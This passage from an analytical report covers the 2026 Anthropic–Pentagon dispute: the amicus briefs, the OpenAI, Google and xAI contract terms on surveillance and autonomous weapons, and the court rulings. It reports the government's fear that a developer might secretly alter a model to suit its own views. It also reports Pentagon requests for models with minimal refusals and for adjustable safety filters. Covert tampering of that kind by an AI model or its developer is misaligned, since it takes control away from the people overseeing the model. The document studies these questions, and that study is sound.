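The 35 also asked Congress to write rules for both uses into law, and to consider reserving supply chain designations for foreign threats. The alliance view predicts that people from business and the military will support the safeguards, oppose the punishment and ask for a lasting rule, as the 35 did. But they were far fewer than the hundreds who signed the founders' letter about retaliation.

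### The amicus briefs

An amicus brief is a written argument that someone outside a case submits to the court. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026), Judge Lin accepted the first five requests to file and let others file without asking, with deadlines of March 13 for Anthropic's supporters and March 17 for its opponents. A Tech Policy Press survey on March 23 found that the briefs overwhelmingly favoured Anthropic. In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit's docket shows twelve briefs supporting Anthropic by March 17. The America First Policy Institute was the government's only outside supporter in that court.

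The briefs split twelve to one, but several groups filed in both courts, and organisations that were content with the blacklisting had little reason to pay lawyers to say so. The contents of the briefs are more informative than the count. The table covers the main ones, and its entries for the former officers and the theologians follow Tech Policy Press' summaries.

| Who filed | Main ground | Limit on surveillance | Limit on weapons |
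|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google employees | The safeguards, and abuse of government power | Endorsed | Endorsed for current AI systems |
| Microsoft | Predictable procurement and a negotiated settlement | Endorsed, without a definition | A looser version, about starting a war |
| Former service secretaries and senior officers | Lawful use of national security powers | Not part of the argument | Not part of the argument |
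| FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute and two others | Free speech and retaliation | Defended in a short section | Supported in a single sentence |
| ACLU and CDT | Privacy | Defended at length | Outside the brief's scope |
| Catholic theologians and ethicists | Catholic moral teaching | Endorsed | Endorsed |

All of them wanted the court to suspend or overturn the designation. Only the employees and the theologians made defending both limits a main part of their argument.

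The employees' brief is closest to Anthropic's position. More than 30 people had signed it when they filed it on March 9, and Tech Policy Press later counted nearly 50. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* describes three arguments: that Anthropic was right to keep its two limits, that the government had used its power improperly, and that this would have serious consequences for the industry. The employees also worried that researchers would stop discussing the risks of AI openly if the government could ruin a company for doing so.

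### More agreement on surveillance than on weapons

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) gave the fullest defence of the surveillance limit in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the attached brief. EFF's examples of data purchases had concerned border and immigration agencies, but the ACLU and CDT showed that the military buys such data too. By their account, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data.

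US Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Military customers also bought data from X-Mode, a company that paid app developers to include its tracking code. The apps included a weather service and a popular Muslim prayer app.

Emil Michael had said that domestic surveillance was not the department's business. The purchases show that the Pentagon already had some of the data it would need for mass surveillance and had obtained it without a warrant. They do not prove him wrong, because an agency can hold such data without profiling the population, and nothing in the brief links Claude to the data.

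AI matters here because it reduces the labour of identifying people in data. A file of the movements of thousands of phones may contain no names. Analysts could work out who owns each phone from where it is at night and during the working day, but that takes time, so they must choose whom to investigate. A model can do it for every phone in the file and add web-browsing records and social media posts. The free-speech groups gave the example of an agency that infers someone's link to a mosque from their visits to the mosque's website, their reactions to its posts and their phone's location during services.

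The ACLU and CDT also explained why a promise of "all lawful uses" did not reassure them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, government lawyers secretly approved a programme of wiretapping without warrants, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. People who suspect they are under government surveillance also struggle to challenge it in court. The government first argues that they cannot prove the surveillance happened, and if they find evidence of it, the government can ask the judge to dismiss the case to protect state secrets.

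The ACLU and CDT supported Anthropic for insisting on a limit on mass surveillance, but they suspected that the limit was too weak. Press reports suggested that the company had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages that the government picks up while targeting foreigners. In a footnote, the two groups wrote that this "invites important questions" about where Anthropic had drawn its line.

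Support for the limit on weapons was thinner and more varied. The ACLU and CDT called the subject important but left it out of their brief. The employees objected to autonomous targeting only by current systems, but put no such condition on their objection to surveillance. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) cited the Vatican's opposition to autonomous weapons since at least 2013. They based their case on life and human dignity, so it would presumably still apply however much the software improved.

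Microsoft (2026) endorsed a limit that sounds similar to Anthropic's but is much looser, telling Judge Lin that AI should not "start a war without human control". Suppose a president orders an attack and commanders then release a swarm of drones that choose their own targets. Microsoft's principle would not forbid the swarm, since humans started the war, but Anthropic's would because no person decided on each attack.

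Microsoft added that its position was "broadly supported by American society", but it cited no poll. Few people would want machines to start wars, so agreement on that point would reveal little about support for Anthropic's stricter limit. Answers about surveillance would also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Someone may agree that the military should be free to use AI for any lawful purpose and still object to the government tracking Americans' phones without a warrant, although the first can include the second. A useful poll would have to describe the particular use and ask separately about the punishment. Sales or app downloads would be even weaker evidence of public support, since a company in the news can gain customers who have no view on its contract.

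### Arguments that would protect any company

Most of the other arguments would apply equally if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon for a different reason. In FIRE's *[Proposed] Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), five groups argued that the government had violated the First Amendment. They said that the decisions Anthropic's staff make about what Claude will and will not produce are expression that officials may not dictate. They also argued that the government had punished the company for its publicly stated views, and quoted Hegseth's complaints about its "ideological whims" as proof.

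The five groups called Anthropic's concerns about both uses "well-founded" and wrote that it was reasonable for a company to insist on its own guardrails against surveillance until the law improved. But the constitutional argument does not depend on those views. *Pentagon’s Retaliation Against Anthropic Threatens Free Speech*, from the Cato Institute, one of the five groups, quotes a Cato scholar who objects to the punishment "whether you agree or disagree with Anthropic's concerns".

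The free-speech argument could later divide the coalition. It relies partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that restrict how social media platforms moderate content. If a developer's design choices are protected speech, a company could also challenge a law that required it to build safeguards into its models. The argument would have much less force against a law that forbade the military to use AI for mass surveillance, because such a law restricts the government rather than the developer's speech. Free-speech groups and AI-safety campaigners could therefore support the same limits on the Pentagon but oppose each other over regulation of the companies.

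The supporters also disagreed about whether the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract. The employees and the founders accepted that it could. FIRE and its partners conceded that the government has more freedom in choosing its suppliers, but argued that even the cancellation was "highly suspect" if retaliation was the motive.

Microsoft's main concern was practical. It sells the Pentagon products that contain Claude, and the formal designation gave contractors no grace period, although the government had given itself six months. Microsoft said that suppliers would have to search their products for Anthropic's technology, rebuild them and perhaps renegotiate their contracts. Every company that builds on another's software would also have to plan for a possible sudden ban. Microsoft wanted a pause so that the two sides could reach a settlement, and it noted that other companies had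 recently agreed terms with the Pentagon, citing OpenAI's agreement. Microsoft might therefore have accepted contract language that the ACLU and CDT would have considered too weak.

Nearly two dozen former service secretaries and senior officers told the court that civilian leaders were misusing national security powers to take revenge on a company. They also feared that technology companies would stop working with the military. Their seniority makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's supporters as hostile to the armed forces, but their argument would equally protect a supplier that placed no safeguards on its AI.

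Tech Policy Press reported similar arguments from others. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that Congress wrote the supply chain law to address covert sabotage, not open negotiation. The union American Federation of Government Employees described the case as part of a campaign against the administration's perceived enemies. ACT, a trade group for app developers, complained that small businesses could not tell what the ban covered. A group of investors and business associations argued that the department had exceeded its authority and violated free speech rights, according to Chambers' *Norton Law Files Amicus Brief in DC Circuit*.

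Silence about the safeguards in court filings is weak evidence of indifference to them. The judges had to decide whether the government had broken the law, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and pages on the dangers of autonomous weapons might have distracted them. The merits of a rule do matter in Congress, and former officers who wrote to it on March 5 endorsed both limits.

This narrowness also suited companies, which could defend Anthropic in court without promising to adopt its limits. Anthropic's disclosure to the California court named Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, so both had a stake in the outcome. Neither appears in Tech Policy Press' survey of the March briefs, in which Microsoft is the only large technology company that filed in its own name.

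### Groups that backed neither side

Four organisations, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, filed a brief in support of neither party. They argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was already illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether a target was lawful. They accused Anthropic and the department of "already jointly committing war crimes" in Iran. They saw the partnership itself as the harm, so in their view a settlement that restored the military's use of Claude would have made things worse.

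Their refusal is a serious problem for the alliance view. The groups that joined Anthropic in court mostly work on privacy and free speech, while these four objected to the military's use of AI in war even with both limits in place. Stop Killer Robots had also been unenthusiastic about the company's standards. The dispute brought Anthropic closer to organisations that already worried about government surveillance, but did much less to bring it closer to those that campaign about what weapons do to people abroad.

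### The second round in June

In June, Anthropic asked Judge Lin for a final ruling, and many of the same groups filed again. The five free-speech organisations filed FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) on June 17. Industry Trade Associations (2026), which included TechNet and CCIA, again supported the company. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which had supported Anthropic in Washington in April, announced another brief on its side in *TPA Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026). Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations (2026) again backed neither party.

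Opposition to the blacklisting lasted at least three months and still ranged from digital-rights campaigners to business lobbies. But a lawsuit makes this kind of cooperation easy, because the court sets the dates, the opponent stays the same and each group can write its own brief. The trade associations did not have to accept EFF's views on surveillance, and the groups did not have to agree on a bill. Most of them could also have kept opposing the designation if Anthropic had given up both limits.

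## What OpenAI, Google and other suppliers agreed to

Anthropic's competitors had more at stake than the supporters who signed a letter or a brief, because the Pentagon was offering them the classified work that Anthropic was about to lose. By May 2026, eight companies had accepted some form of "lawful use" term. The public has seen parts of only two of those agreements, OpenAI's and Google's.

Elon Musk's xAI signed first. On February 23, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, a defence official confirmed that xAI would put its model, Grok, on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and administration officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to do the same. One source told Axios that the Pentagon had gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency" but that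 the two were "not close to getting a deal", though they reached one four days later.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI published extracts from its contract on February 28. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The first two sound like Anthropic's limits, but the contract wording that is supposed to secure them is narrower.

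The extract first lets the department use the model "for all lawful purposes". It bars the model from being used to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. On surveillance, the original text required the department to handle private information in compliance with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and several other authorities. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

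These clauses forbid only what the law already forbids, so the department gives up nothing by agreeing to them. The supplier does gain the right to end the contract if the department breaks the law, and OpenAI points out that it could terminate its contract if the department violated it. But a supplier that had just watched the government blacklist Anthropic would have reason to hesitate to use that right.

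OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on contract wording. It runs the model on cloud servers rather than installing it on weapons or other devices in the field. It also keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will monitor the work. If this description is accurate, OpenAI has an advantage over Anthropic, which could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

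That degree of control is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic that no supplier should be able to interfere with lawful operations. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous Astral Codex Ten post written in consultation with an expert in national security law, finds no way for OpenAI's limits to hold unless its filters may block some lawful uses. If they may, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a power it had told Anthropic no company could have. Otherwise, the filters can only stop uses that were already illegal. OpenAI has not published the clause that would show whether its filters may block lawful uses.

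*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract paperwork, released in September, in which the department sought a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the paperwork through a freedom of information lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the paperwork was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not contain it.

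The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after reporters contacted OpenAI. A separate paper shows that both parties signed an amendment with the same number on February 6, but the evidence does not establish that OpenAI accepted the phrase. Even if the document was a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted the model to refuse less often and the contract to contain fewer restrictions.

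### The March amendment

Critics attacked the published wording at once. Fortune (2026) reported on March 2 that legal and policy experts saw a possible gap in the law on large-scale analysis of Americans' data. OpenAI announced new language the same day, under which the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department also "understands" this to forbid deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

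The new clause is substantially broader. It covers any domestic surveillance, not only mass surveillance, and explicitly mentions purchased data. According to Amodei, the last obstacle in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had been a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. If he is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI on Monday something close to what it had refused Anthropic the previous week.

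The qualifying words may explain why it could. EFF objected to "intentionally" because the government has long described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental to the surveillance of foreigners. Tech Policy Press raised the same doubt about "deliberate". The clause also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. That reading would make the sentence about bought data almost pointless, so a court might well reject it if a case got that far.

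OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services, and wrote that serving them would take "a new agreement". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this requirement "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds easier to arrange. Neither of the two clauses OpenAI published contains the exclusion. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week had only raised more questions.

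### Google and the May agreements

Google amended its Pentagon contract on April 27 to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It confirmed the deal the next day. The technology news site The Information first reported the terms, and eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) identifies the contract as Google's existing $200 million agreement.

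According to the clause on the two disputed uses, as quoted by The Next Web, the system is not intended for either use, and the military "should not" use it for either one without "appropriate human oversight and control". This wording expresses a hope rather than the duty that "shall not" would have created. Experts told Fortune that the clause places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

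Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, interpreted this as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company "can't veto usage".

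OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but Google accepted weaker terms two months later. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google OpenAI's terms or Google did not insist on them.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that seven were named that morning and Oracle was added a few hours later. The first seven were SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no other limit. Oracle (2026) said its own agreement was "for lawful use".

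Microsoft is the most notable signatory because in March it had told Judge Lin that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control. Its contract may contain those principles, but neither party has published it. Amazon and Google, both minority investors in Anthropic, also signed while Anthropic was still in court over its refusal.

Congress knew little more about the contracts than the public did. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July 6 letter to Hegseth that the department had released almost nothing about them beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company language that it withheld from Anthropic. She also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic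 to drop its objections.

By September, the contracts signed in 2025 were partly public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four original suppliers, including Anthropic, had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The documents included one contract for OpenAI's classified work, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

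Meanwhile, the department's use of the new suppliers was growing. On August 31 it announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September officials described early deployments of models tuned for the military, Vincent also reported. Tuning can teach a model military vocabulary and can also make it refuse fewer requests.

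### The terms side by side

The table compares the three companies whose models were the likeliest substitutes for Claude. The entries for OpenAI include the March amendment.

| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not" include domestic mass surveillance without appropriate oversight | No public limit |
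| Bought personal data | No deliberate tracking | No known clause | No public limit |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" include them without appropriate oversight | No public limit |
| Safety filters | OpenAI has full discretion | Google adjusts them on request | Unknown |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Excluded for now, according to OpenAI | No known exclusion | Unknown |
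| Basis for the public's knowledge | Extracts chosen by OpenAI | Passages reported by the press | Statements by officials |

On the available evidence, OpenAI's terms are the strictest of the three. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's terms "strictly weaker". Bullock agreed that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee something on surveillance and that Google's did not, but he warned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its published assurances.

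None of the three suppliers is known to have secured both of Anthropic's limits in full. OpenAI came closest on surveillance. On weapons, it accepted a clause that follows existing policy, which is roughly what the Pentagon said it had offered Anthropic.

### Bought location data and the meaning of "lawful"

Every one of these agreements depends on what the law already forbids. An invented case shows how much it leaves open.

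Suppose a Pentagon command wants to find people who may be helping a foreign government. It buys a year of location records for two million phones in and around an American city from a data broker. It uses a model to identify each phone's owner and attach other purchased records, such as web browsing histories. An officer then types a request for everyone who visited a certain consulate and later attended a certain protest.

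The Fourth Amendment is the obvious obstacle, since it protects people from unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain a person's location data from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it could buy such data without one. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* quotes an internal memo in which the agency "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data. The agency's opinion does not bind a court, but people whose data is searched will probably never learn of it, so they are unlikely to challenge the practice in court.

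The other laws do not prevent the transaction either. FISA mainly covers wiretaps and similar collection for intelligence purposes, and the command has not intercepted anything. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended a programme in which the government collected telephone records in bulk, but it does not stop a broker from selling data. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the military's part in law enforcement, and the command is not arresting anyone. Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, and the department's own directives require a foreign intelligence purpose. The command has such a purpose, and the executive branch can rewrite those rules anyway.

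An anonymous post on Astral Codex Ten concludes that the government may generally analyse data it has bought as it likes, and that the main exception, under *Carpenter*, is some phone location data. In its memo, the agency rejects even that exception.

The time it took to identify people used to give them some protection where the law did not. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to identify the owner of one phone, two million phones would take about 330 years of full-time work. A hundred copies of a model, each taking two seconds per phone, could finish in about 11 hours. These speeds are assumptions, but even if the model were ten times slower, the job would take less than five days.

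xAI's known terms would not prevent the search, because "all lawful use" permits whatever the government's lawyers consider legal. Google's clause would be an embarrassment to the command but little more. The officer could also argue that a human being was overseeing the search, since the clause objects to surveillance "without appropriate human oversight". If Gemini refused the request, the department could ask Google to change the filter.

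OpenAI's original wording probably would not have stopped the command either. The purpose was foreign intelligence, and an officer who asks a specific question can say that the monitoring is not "unconstrained". The March amendment is much better because, on a plain reading, it forbids deliberate tracking through commercially acquired information, which includes singling out Americans who attended a protest.

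The command could still try to get around the restriction. It might ask only for foreign visitors to the consulate, have the model process data from two million mostly American phones to find them, and then call the Americans' data incidental. Excluding intelligence agencies would not necessarily prevent this, because other parts of the Pentagon, such as Special Operations Command, have also bought phone-tracking tools.

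Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes Anthropic's contract as part of a pilot programme. The contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance even if it was lawful, which is the simplest answer to this case. But Anthropic could not see the command's requests, so it would have depended on someone inside the government to report a breach. The best safeguard on this point would combine Anthropic's wording with the access OpenAI says it has to its own servers.

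### An autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09

The law is even looser on weapons. As Warren's letter notes, no statute forbids the department to use lethal autonomous weapons in war. Suppose the department builds drones that circle over a front line while a model on a distant server selects and attacks vehicles, with nobody approving each strike. Directive 3000.09 allows this if the weapon passes its tests and senior officials approve it, and a commander's decision to launch the drones may count as "appropriate" human judgment.

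OpenAI's clause would then forbid nothing, because it applies only where a rule "requires human control". The company's main answer is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which its cloud-only agreement excludes. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model can steer a drone from a server, as a human pilot steers one from a distant base. An enemy can jam the connection, and a Google researcher told Fortune that today's language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. These are good reasons to doubt that such a weapon would work well soon, but they do not make it a breach of contract.

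OpenAI also says that its contract preserves today's standards even if the government later changes the rules. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive dated January 25, 2023 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, and the opening permission refers only to "applicable law". A legal expert considered OpenAI's interpretation highly unusual. This began to matter in practice in June, when President Trump ordered an update of the directive.

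Google's clause is broader than Anthropic's limit in one way, because it mentions "target selection" and so could cover software that only recommends a strike. But the clause allows such uses with "appropriate human oversight", and "appropriate" is as flexible there as in the directive. Anthropic's limit would have excluded the drones because no person decides on each attack.

### Employees' influence on their employers

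OpenAI's amendment is the clearest sign that pressure could change a contract. Nolan lists dissent among OpenAI's staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, was among those who left over the agreement. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

Employees were only partly responsible for the change, since customers and legal experts were complaining at the same time. The pressure improved the wording of a clause, but OpenAI kept the contract and the "all lawful purposes" term.

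Google's employees had less success. In February they wrote letters asking for the same two limits as Anthropic's. In the April letter, they asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. According to The Decoder, the signatories argued that Google could not know how the military was using its models on secret networks, so refusing the work was the only guarantee against harm. Their argument followed from what the Anthropic case had revealed about enforcement, but they were asking Google to give up far more than they had in February.

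More than 580 people had signed by April 27, the day Google amended the contract. By early May the total was about a thousand, roughly 0.5 per cent of the staff of Google's parent company. Google did not withdraw, and told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies that support national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

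In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, after a staff revolt. A former employee who resigned over the project told Fortune that such revolts have become harder for several reasons. Layoffs have made workers more cautious, and companies hope AI will replace some engineers. Technology workers were never well organised, partly because employers treated them well. Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest, which left employees with fewer places to find one another.

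A current DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal, or even about the letter, because managers had said so little. This testimony comes from two critics of the company, and nobody has measured how much each cause matters. The account of the forums is still persuasive, because people cannot sign a letter they have not heard of.

In February 2025, Google removed from its public principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, so protesters could no longer hold it to that promise. By the time Google signed in April, OpenAI and xAI had already signed and the government had punished the one company that refused. In the earlier two-company example, refusal made sense only for a company confident that its rival would also refuse, and Google knew that its rivals had accepted.

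Google has kept some restraint on military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Reviewers could judge that project because they knew its purpose. When a contract supplies a general-purpose model on a classified network, they have no specific use to examine, and the engineers who build the model may never learn what the military did with it.

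## Whether the government may punish a company for refusing

OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers signed their agreements while the courts were still deciding whether the Pentagon could lawfully punish Anthropic for refusing. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled in California that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain.

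The rulings concern different measures under different statutes, so they conflict less than they seem to. But the Washington ruling upheld the measure that matters most to a defence supplier. While that ruling stands, a company can lose its military business, including work it does through other contractors, for openly insisting on limits in a contract.

### Two statutes and two designations

Hegseth's determination of March 3 cited two laws, and each led to a separate designation. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code grew out of a 2010 defence bill. Senators feared at the time that the global market in information technology had exposed military networks to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies may use it too.

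Both laws define a supply chain risk by what someone might do to a product. Under section 3252, it is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 refers instead to "any person", adds the extraction of data, and ends the list with "otherwise manipulate". The Washington case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate".

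| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What the designation blocks | Anthropic's products in national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems and on defence contracts |
| Safeguard at issue in court | A reasoned finding that no less intrusive measure is available, explained to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the secretary may postpone in an urgent case |
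| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome so far | Lin struck the designation down | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Neither law goes as far as the announcements of February 27. Suppose an engineering company uses Claude in a targeting system for the Pentagon, in a website for the Department of Education and in its own personnel office. Either designation would keep Claude out of the targeting system but would not affect the other two uses. The president's order would have ended the use of Claude in the website. Hegseth's post would have made the company choose between keeping its Pentagon contracts and using Claude in its personnel office. The company may now keep Claude in the website and the personnel office, but not in the targeting system.

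### The California case

Lin's preliminary injunction of March 26 restored the situation before the president's post. The government appealed on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Meanwhile, Lin went on to a final decision without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

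Her August order for the Northern District of California covers the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not just that it could have.

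The government argued that no protected speech was involved because Anthropic had only discussed the terms of a contract. Lin replied that contract talks can raise questions of great public importance, and that the limits on the government's use of AI were one. The government also said it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this partly because the government had said in another filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its moral views, whatever the contract allowed. On that theory, the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had signed.

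Hegseth's ultimatum fits her account less well, because he demanded that the company sign, not that it keep quiet. Amodei had already made his views public, and the threat may have been a reaction to that. But the ultimatum is some evidence that a quiet refusal would also have had consequences. The argument that the government retaliated is strongest for the two posts of February 27, which attacked the company's ideology and extended the punishment far beyond military systems.

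Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to the speech of its employees and contractors than to that of other people. A public agency may sometimes drop a contractor whose statements disrupt its work. Judges weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the agency's interest in getting its work done, using a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a schoolteacher's case. Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had gone beyond its role as a customer when it told other companies whom they could do business with. She added that the government would have lost under that test too, since it had no evidence that such broad measures were necessary. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

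Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. A company has a right to be heard when officials damage its reputation and take away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese firm that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". In an emergency, the government may act before holding a hearing, for example to stop a suspected terrorist group from moving its money, but Lin saw no such urgency here. A hearing could also have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon's memorandum relied on the mistaken assumption that Anthropic could control Claude during a military operation. Anthropic learned of that reasoning only after it had sued.

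The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. Lin read the law as a defence against covert sabotage, and she saw no reason to infer from months of open negotiation that a company would secretly tamper with its software. If being stubborn and asking awkward questions were enough to make a supplier an adversary, she reasoned, the law would place no real limit on the secretary.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contains no discussion of one, although the department could have stopped buying Claude. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the explanation the law requires. The regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government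 called these errors harmless, but an intelligence official with no part in the negotiations might have judged the company differently.

Lin decided to cancel the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and to permanently bar agencies from carrying out the measures. She refused to delay the injunction by even seven days, because the government had obeyed her temporary order for five months without identifying any harm from it. Any appeal of this ruling would also go to the Ninth Circuit.

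The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude by lawful means. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products, because it had not shown that the order clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A presidential order to change suppliers for reasons unrelated to speech might therefore survive a legal challenge.

### The Washington case

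Anthropic had less success in Washington from the beginning. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The court weighed the harm to each side and described Anthropic's as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", in a passage quoted by MeriTalk.

At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by President Trump, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026) reported that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach". The three judges split the same way in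 September.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's central finding, that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a national security risk. According to the case summary that accompanies the D.C. Circuit docket, the opinion also held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, since weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

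According to CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, Anthropic argued that section 4713 was meant for hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier without ill intent could not be a supply chain risk. Katsas and Rao, who formed the majority, disagreed. They read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

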